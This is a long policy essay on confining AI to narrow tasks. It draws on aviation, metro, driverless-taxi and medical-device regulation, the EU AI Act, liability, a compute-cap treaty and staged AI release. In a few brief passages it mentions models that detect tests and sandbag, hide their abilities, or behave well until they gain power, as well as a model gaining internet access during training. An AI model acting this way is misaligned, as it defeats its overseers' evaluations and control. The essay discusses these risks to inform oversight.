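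Driverless trains have a good but not perfect safety record. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit a buffer, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused a train to set off backwards from a terminus, injuring more than a dozen. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driverless train collided with an empty train that a staff member was driving manually, injuring about 200. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after getting caught between the platform doors and a train on a driverless line.

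Driverless metro lines carry millions of people a day and have had few serious accidents, so a system can run unattended for decades at low risk if its builders control nearly everything it encounters. This isn't evidence that automation made metros safer, because metros with drivers are also very safe.

Those surroundings also helped to keep the use narrow. Safety authorities typically approve a particular line, and extending driverless operation beyond it takes visible construction work, not just a change of settings. Paris fitted platform doors at the stations on its century-old Line 1 before switching it to driverless trains, a change completed in 2012. Operators had little to gain from breaking the limit, so metros are weak evidence about whether a regulator could have restrained a company that badly wanted to break it.

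An AI system that sorts invoices on a computer with no outside connection is like a metro train on a closed track. An agent that browses the web is more like a vehicle on a public road, because strangers decide what it encounters. A developer can try to build a closed software environment, but Anthropic's security tests showed that the developer may be wrong about whether it is closed.

### What a licence needs in order to hold

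A regulator also has to be able and willing to stop a use it has already allowed. An FAA risk analysis after the Lion Air crash estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, Good Morning America reported. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

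Stopping a product becomes harder as more people depend on it. By 1979 many American towns relied on nuclear electricity. After the Three Mile Island accident that year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended new operating licences until the following February, but it didn't close every plant already running. An AI regulator could make stopping easier by requiring each user to keep a fallback, such as clerks who can still process refunds, and by practising a shutdown before an emergency.

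The agency also needs to be independent of the people who want the product to spread. Making it a separate agency helps, but without enough expert staff it may hand reviews back to the companies, as the FAA did. Governments that see AI as a race with a rival country have the same motive to hurry that American officials had in 1954.

A regulator could track changes by licensing a particular combination of model, tools and permissions, and requiring the company to report any alteration before using it. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would similarly lapse if the system were altered. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the staff, so the regulator would have to specify which changes need a new safety assessment. These should include an increase in what the system can do without approval, even if the company calls it minor. The regulator also needs reports of failures from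 every user, because one clinic may see only a single case of a fault that is common across the country.

The licence has to cover use as well as sale. If a regulator approves a model for drafting patients' letters but lets clinics use it to prescribe, the approval limits only what the developer can advertise. The regulator could instead require the developer to block prescribing in the software and require clinics to keep logs that inspectors can read.

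As with the voluntary limits, a few well-known cases can't show how often licensing works. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which criticised the FAA over the 737 MAX, also noted the agency's historically excellent safety record. Licensing worked well for most of the aircraft the FAA approved, but it failed on a change that the agency's certification engineers didn't know about.

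## Writing the limit into law, liability and treaties

A legislature can restrict how people use AI or how capable AI systems may be. A rule on use might forbid clinics from letting a model prescribe medication. An inspector can check compliance by reading a clinic's instructions, software permissions and logs, but doing this across thousands of clinics would be a huge job. A rule on capability might forbid training models above a certain level. Few companies can train the most capable models, so there are fewer places to inspect. But nobody can measure a model's capability directly, so inspectors have to rely on tests or on the amount of computing used to train it.

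### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates use. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which companies may still sell if they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine's safety controls, or because its purpose is on a list. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration, but it doesn't include the shop's refund assistant.

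The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the company supplying it (the provider) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a general model as suitable for almost anything, the model's intended purpose includes high-risk uses. The provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service while its advertising promotes them. A customer who repurposes a low-risk system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

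### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk. A system can qualify if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", improves work a person has finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment.

According to the Commission, an AI system that sorts university applications by the level of course applied for is doing a narrow procedural task, but one that scores or ranks the applicants is not, because its output affects who gets in. The same distinction applies in visa offices, where software may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but loses the exemption if it labels a document "useful" or suggests what the official should do next.

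Adding a human reviewer doesn't qualify a system for the exemption. A system also can't qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate someone's character, health or likely behaviour. The Commission treats connected systems as one if together they influence a decision on the high-risk list, so a company can't gain the exemption by splitting a ranking system into parts that seem harmless separately. The retailer with four separately approved systems lacked this kind of combined review.

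The exemption depends on how narrow a system's role in a decision is, not on how narrow the model is. A university can qualify if it uses one of the most capable general models to sort applications, but not if it uses a tiny purpose-built model to score applicants. The exemption doesn't depend on reliability either. The Commission's draft requires no separate risk assessment once a system meets one of the conditions, so a sorter that misfiles one application in ten could still qualify.

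The provider initially judges for itself whether its system's role is narrow, keeps a written justification and registers the system in a public database. Authorities can later examine the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement for these systems, but the law firm Freshfields reports that legislators kept it. Without it, authorities would have had trouble finding the systems they ought to check.

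A newer part of the Act relies less on how providers describe their systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and any system without reasonable safeguards that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images. A provider can't defend itself by pointing to a harmless stated purpose. Legislators could write the narrow-task exemption the same way, so that a provider loses it if the system readily does more than its description allows.

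The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard on high-risk systems by October 2026. Until December 2027, the exemption therefore spares providers from duties that don't yet apply to anyone. The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

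### How liability changes the choice

A government can also let companies decide which tasks their AI may do, but make the companies pay for the harm they cause. Under fault-based liability, a victim has to show that the company was careless, while under strict liability the company pays even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose an insurer can either use AI only to sort claims or let a general agent settle them on its own. The agent would earn an extra $4 million a year, but it would cause an average of $6 million of harm a year, compared with $1 million for the sorter. If victims can prove carelessness for half the harm, the agent adds $2.5 million to the insurer's liability costs, and the insurer chooses the agent. If strict liability applies to both systems, the agent adds $5 million, and the insurer keeps the sorter.

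Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a mixture of strict and fault-based liability. Strict liability would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Fault-based liability would still apply to other systems. In the example, the agent would then add $5.5 million to the insurer's costs, so the mixture favours the modest choice slightly more than strict liability for everyone would. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

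This would be a substantial change in the United States. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998, influential guidance for judges moved liability for badly designed products closer to a negligence test. Courts that follow it weigh a product's risks against its usefulness.

To keep fault-based liability, a developer would have to make a case to an approved auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or show that it used little computing power. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a "narrow" system as one designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks. A general model that drafts a clinic's letters doesn't fit that definition. It might count as passive because it takes no actions, but a passive system must remain so "even under modest modification", and connecting a model to new tools is a modest modification.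 Aguirre's approach is therefore nearly the reverse of the EU's, because its exemptions suit narrow models much better than the narrow deployments that companies mostly use.

Sam Liccardo, a member of the US House of Representatives, has proposed a different exemption, which would protect developers from state liability for a category of risk if their model met the best safety practices set by a federal centre for that category. This would reward careful development, but a developer could still qualify with a general-purpose model.

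Heavy liability could also go too far. Lawfare published an argument that liability for a simple software oversight could destroy even a large company, because exposure is hard to limit. This objection is stronger against strict liability for all software than against Aguirre's proposal, which would leave ordinary narrow software under existing rules.

The opposite problem is a company too small to pay for the harm it causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which the leading AI firms would share liability for harm that one of them couldn't cover. Each firm would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done.

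### Insurers' exclusions and standards

Insurers can restrict AI without a new law by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts forms for much of the industry. The broadest version excludes injury and damage arising from any generative AI. It removes cover for a clinic's letter-writing model as well as for an unsupervised agent, so it discourages both and gives a company no particular reason to choose the narrower one.

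An insurer that covered the letters but excluded the agent would have more influence on that choice. It would need a way to tell a well-controlled system from a poorly controlled one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, tries to provide this with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that links insurance to audits and tests. Insurers could use such a standard to charge less for a system with a tight, enforced task boundary.

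A company with little to lose may go ahead without insurance. Compulsory insurance would affect it more, because the premium would reflect all the harm its system might do. If no insurer offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

### A treaty based on computing power

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, usually regulate capability. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. It doesn't set a technical limit.

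Aguirre does. He would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, counting the training of the model, and cap the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. The count would include any other models that supplied training data, so a developer couldn't evade the cap by training a huge model and distilling it into a small one. Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of his three properties a system has to a high degree:

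| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and ability | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
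| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Aguirre's examples put AlphaFold in tier 1, so narrow scientific tools would face few obstacles. Tier 3 amounts to a ban until developers can offer the guarantee. A system counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks unsupervised, and many general models of late 2026 meet that definition. Restricting one of these models to handling a clinic's letters might not lower its tier.

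Aguirre proposes that the United States first ask companies to halt any training run above the cap, then require them to register runs above 10²⁵ operations. Next, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not join.

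The agency would verify the caps through the chips. Manufacturers could build in hardware that reports a chip's location, limits which other chips it can connect to, and stops it working unless a regulator regularly renews permission. Only a handful of companies make the relevant hardware, and inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's models or data. This would make the caps much easier to verify than a treaty listing permitted tasks, since one government could hardly check what millions of users in another country were asking their models to do.

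### What better algorithms do to the caps

A cap on computing limits what AI can do only as long as greater capability requires more computing. Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms may force the agency to lower the caps, or eventually make them largely irrelevant.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year and 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three years. The three-year figure is less than half the level at which Aguirre would require a company to register its training run. To keep the cap equally strict, the agency would have to divide it by six every year, and the member states would have to agree to each cut.

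The original cap already looks too high to stop much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The cap is ten times that figure. Aguirre's method of counting might give higher totals, because it adds the computation of models that supplied training data, but the cap would still leave a lot of room.

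A much lower cap would cover those models, but it might also cover narrow ones. The number of operations doesn't indicate what a model can do, and a weather model or driving system may need a lot of computing for its one job. A treaty meant to leave narrow AI unrestricted would then need an exception for it, and inspectors would have to decide which models qualified.

### Whether an inspector could recognise a narrow model

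Some models are easy to recognise as narrow. AlphaFold takes in descriptions of molecules and predicts their shapes, and an inspector can see from its design that it can't write an email. Low computation is also good evidence that a model isn't highly general, at least until algorithms improve a lot.

A language model that its developer describes as medical is much harder to judge. An inspector can show that the model has other abilities by finding one, but can't prove that it has none, even if it fails a thousand tests in chemistry and programming. The inspector may have used the wrong prompts, or the model may be hiding what it can do. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model detects a test and performs below its ability.

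The inspector also has to consider whether the model could regain the abilities it lost, since a little further training can undo a method such as Exclusive Unlearning. A stricter inspection would retrain a copy on other subjects for a set time and measure how much ability returned. The result would apply only to the amount of training tried. For instance, if a day's training on ten chips didn't restore the model's knowledge of chemistry, a better-funded team might still succeed.

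Even a sound result applies only to the copy that the inspector tested, and the operator could swap in another model afterwards. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved file, and chips with the right security features could block anything else from running. But that would require control over all the chips the operator might use. Aguirre's system would closely supervise only large clusters, so a small model that someone had secretly retrained could run elsewhere.

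Inspectors therefore have a better chance of verifying a low limit on computing power, or the permissions of a particular system at a particular site, than of certifying that a language model is narrow. If a treaty exempted "narrow AI" by name, a signatory could cheat by claiming that a general model was narrow, and inspectors would have difficulty disproving it.

### Where politics stood at the end of 2026

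Governments and companies made several proposals in 2026, and none of them would restrict AI in general to narrow tasks.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would briefly restrict one use of AI. The other rules would govern how companies develop and test models, and a model that passed could do any job.

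The plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take over both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist it.

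Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but let them continue to regulate its use. A state could still forbid AI from prescribing drugs in its clinics, but only Congress could limit the underlying model. In July the draft's sponsors introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, like some state laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's account, that threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

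The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker still. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The talks between the United States and China came closest to a limit on autonomy. Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would restrict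 autonomy only in the military and leave companies free to automate everything else. No written statement from the talks included the rule, so neither government has a text to hold the other to.

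## When and how to widen the limit

A limit that suits this year's models may be too strict for next year's, so a company or government that restricts AI needs a way to decide when a system is ready for a wider task. The easiest mistake to make is treating a good record on the old task as evidence about the new one.

### A procedure for widening

Suppose the online shop wants to raise its refund assistant's limit from $50 to $500. It could proceed like this:

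1. Before testing, the shop writes down the evidence it will require. With a $500 limit, the assistant may get at most 0.8% of requests wrong, so by the 3/n rule it needs about 380 trials without an error, all on refunds of the new size.
2. The shop changes one element of the task boundary at a time. It doesn't start accepting photographs of damaged goods in the same month.
3. It limits exposure. At first only one customer in 20 gets the higher limit, and the daily cap stays at $2,000.
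4. It keeps a way back. Staff still handle some large refunds themselves, and two wrong payments in a week restore the old limit automatically.
5. Someone other than the product's owner decides. The manager who runs the assistant gains from faster refunds, so the finance director, who answers for the losses, approves each step.

Writing the requirement down first keeps the shop from repeating the test until the assistant passes by chance. An assistant that fails 0.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing on one try, but roughly a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

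Changing one element at a time makes it easier to find the cause if errors increase. But two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Few people would forge a photograph of a broken lamp to get $50, but some might for $500. When the shop later accepts photographs, it therefore has to test them at the higher limit. Widening can also attract new kinds of customers, which is a reason to limit exposure even after the system passes a test on last year's requests.

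A new model counts as a change too, even if it has a higher benchmark score.

### Evidence that doesn't transfer

Suppose the accounts department's system has changed bank details 10,000 times without an error. That puts its failure rate below about 0.03%, well within the 0.1% limit. The company then buys another firm and wants the system to handle that firm's suppliers, half of whom have foreign accounts.

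Only 2% of the original changes involved foreign accounts, so the system has had 200 trials on them. Its failure rate on those accounts could be about 1.5%, or 15 times the limit. At that rate, an unattended change to a foreign account would save about $10 but lose about $150 on average. Across all the new firm's suppliers, the failure rate could be 0.75%, 25 times the bound that the original record seemed to give.

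The system may be excellent at foreign accounts, but the department doesn't know. To find out, the department needs about 2,800 more clean trials on them. Waiting for these to arrive in the old mix of work would mean processing another 140,000 changes. It would be quicker to let the system propose changes for the new firm while clerks make them by hand, and to investigate every disagreement.

The department can do this calculation only if its log records which accounts are foreign. The same problem could go unnoticed if it involved a difference that nobody thought to record, such as whether the letters are translations.

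### Twin-engine aircraft

For decades, US rules normally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. Airlines therefore used aircraft with three or four engines on most long ocean routes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit as engines became more reliable. These are the main steps, with the requirements under the guidance in force before 2007 and, in the last row, the engine standard for going further:

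| Longest permitted diversion | First allowed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | Caribbean routes only at first |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year's experience with the aircraft |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | No more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of flying under the 120-minute limit |
| 207 minutes | 2000 | An existing 180-minute approval, in the North Pacific only, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route |
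| Over 180 minutes more generally | 2007 | About 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |

The 120-minute step opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine aircraft, as Chiles (2007), in *ETOPS Redefined*, explains.

Diversions could get longer without adding risk if engines became more reliable. On a ten-hour flight with two engines that just meet the 120-minute standard, one fails about once in 1,000 flights. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is one in 10,000, so both fail about once in ten million flights. With engines that just meet the stricter standard and a three-hour diversion, both fail about once in 42 million flights. The risk is proportional to the diversion time but to the square of the shutdown rate, so the better engines more than made up for the extra hour.

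This calculation assumes the engines fail independently. A mechanic could disable both by making the same mistake on each, so the FAA also required special procedures for maintaining paired systems.

The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged a combination of aircraft and engine. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have only about a 1.5% chance of having five or fewer shutdowns in that many hours, five being the number expected at the stricter rate. The sample was therefore large enough to tell a 120-minute engine from a 180-minute one. The hours could come from flights over land, where engines run the same way but a shutdown is much less dangerous.

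The fallback had to improve along with the engines. Fire suppression systems in the cargo hold had to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, and crews needed a suitable airport with acceptable weather. After approval, the FAA monitored shutdown rates across the worldwide fleet and could withdraw permission.

Airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft on the longer routes because two engines burn less fuel than three. Trans World Airlines' Boeing 767 burned 3.2 tonnes less fuel an hour from Boston to Paris than the three-engine aircraft the airline could have used, and the airline spent $2.6 million on each 767 to meet the 120-minute requirements. Airlines had to become more reliable to get past the limit, which gave them a commercial reason to spend money on safety.

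By 2007, airlines had made more than 5.5 million of these flights, and the shutdown rate was less than half that of the 1980s, according to a document published by AeroSavvy (2015). Regulators did allow shortcuts. The FAA let the Boeing 777 start at 180 minutes with no service record, after extensive tests and evidence that it lacked the flaws of earlier designs. European authorities started it at 120 minutes and asked for a year of flying before allowing 180.

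### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, widens its service in a similar order in each city. Its cars first drive themselves with a specialist on board. Waymo then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 invited riders between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone. It tests motorways separately before offering them to passengers. When it adopted a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put the specialist back on board.

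By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

To make this comparison, Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, regardless of fault. It takes the human rate from police reports in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in the data to March 2026 would still be about 73%. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that other researchers can download.

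The average human driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion, because American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles.

The record is much thinner for some cities than the total suggests. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles by March. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of having none. None of the five areas gets much snow. In July, Waymo was preparing to run cars without a specialist in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. Hundreds of millions of miles on dry roads don't show how the cars will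 handle it.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, also expanded in stages. In August 2023, California regulators allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as designed after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. This attempt to reach a minimal risk condition injured her further, so a fallback needs as much testing as the normal task.

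Cruise later estimated a similar crash would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of the fault showing up by then was at most about 40%. One crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall. But Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, and later admitted the report was false. The California DMV suspended its driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024. Regulators can't base each step on a company's record if the company conceals its failures.

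### Medical devices with approved change plans

A manufacturer in the United States normally needs new FDA permission before it significantly changes a medical device. Manufacturers may want to retrain AI every few months, so the FDA lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the effects on risk. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

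For example, a company that sells software for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the software to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs on 500 images from that scanner, without getting worse on images from the old scanners. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The company couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new purpose.

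IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries on September 4, 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. The FDA says the list isn't comprehensive. Most of the devices do narrow jobs. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found the devices concentrated in specialties that rely on images.

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that no FDA-approved AI device used generative AI or a large language model as of September. MedTech Dive describes models with many possible uses as a challenge for regulators. A change plan works when the manufacturer can list the device's inputs and outputs, and nobody can do that for a model that answers any question. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model also may not control when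 that model changes. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA asks manufacturers to say in their public summaries whether a device includes a language model, so that a future version of the list can identify those devices. A clinic can generally use a language model to draft letters without FDA authorisation, because the rules for devices don't cover most administrative software.

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In an earlier count of 1,247 devices, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% had taken this route. Comparing each product only with the last one allows performance to decline gradually. If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the version before, the tenth replacement could be ten points worse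 than the original even though every version passed its comparison. The shop should therefore test each new version against the original reliability target.

### Staged release at OpenAI

AI laboratories also widen access to their models in stages. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

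During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. In the second stage, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

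OpenAI limits exposure by giving models to its own staff first, and it offers some abilities in biology and cyberdefence only to vetted users. It can also stop its research models' output within 35 seconds, though recalling a public model would be harder. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them gained limited internet access.

The stages widen several elements at once. When a model moves from research to internal use, its users, tools and tasks all change. A year of 120-minute flights was good evidence about 180-minute flights, but weeks in a sealed environment are much weaker evidence about how a model will work with live source code. The final stage also has no narrow task boundary, because customers can give the model almost any job except some dangerous uses that OpenAI blocks. Staged release can introduce a general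 system carefully, but a company that wants a narrow deployment still has to draw its own boundary.

The evidence is also less exact than a shutdown rate. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning training. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

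OpenAI also makes the final decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four outside assessors who can examine the company's models and safeguards. An airline, by contrast, couldn't lengthen its routes without approval from the FAA, the FDA's counterpart in aviation.

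### Temporary and permanent limits

If every clean record justifies widening the limit again, a narrow deployment may eventually stop being narrow. That could fulfil the strategy or end it, depending on why people adopted the restriction.

People worried about everyday errors have always aimed to match the task to the system's reliability, so widening the limit when good evidence supports it fulfils their strategy. Keeping a limit after the reason for it has gone also does harm. If Waymo's estimate is right, keeping a human driver in every car would have led to hundreds more crashes with injuries. OpenAI takes a similar view of limits on capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as confidence in safety improves and people become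 more capable. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

People worried about losing control have more reason to object. Forty small steps, each supported by a low error rate, could turn the refund assistant into a system that runs the whole shop. The evidence for each step would cover mistakes in refunds, prices or orders, but not what the system might do once it combined autonomy, generality and ability. A model that recognises tests could also behave well until it had more power. A record of few errors would therefore not be enough to justify ending Aguirre's proposed ban.

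Some limits exist for reasons that better performance doesn't remove. A country may want a person to decide whether to use lethal force because somebody should be accountable for it, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. A hospital may keep some work for its doctors so that they can still do it when the system fails. In aviation, the FAA's 2003 proposal *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* accepted that engines had become so reliable that the risk of losing both was no longer the main constraint. It still advised two-engine aircraft to stay within 180 minutes of an airport whenever possible, because a fire or a sick passenger can force a landing however good the engines are.

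Limits that sound permanent can also be temporary. In 1980, the head of the FAA reportedly said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine aircraft fly long routes over water, and the agency allowed it five years later. By 2011 it had approved a version of the Boeing 777 for diversions of up to 330 minutes. As the FAA raised the time limit, it kept the requirement to plan for a diversion.

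A company can do the same by writing the reason beside each limit. The shop's $50 cap exists because of errors, so the finance director can raise it when the error rate is low enough. The rule that the assistant can't change its own permissions exists because the shop wants to stay in control, so no number of correct refunds should justify removing it.
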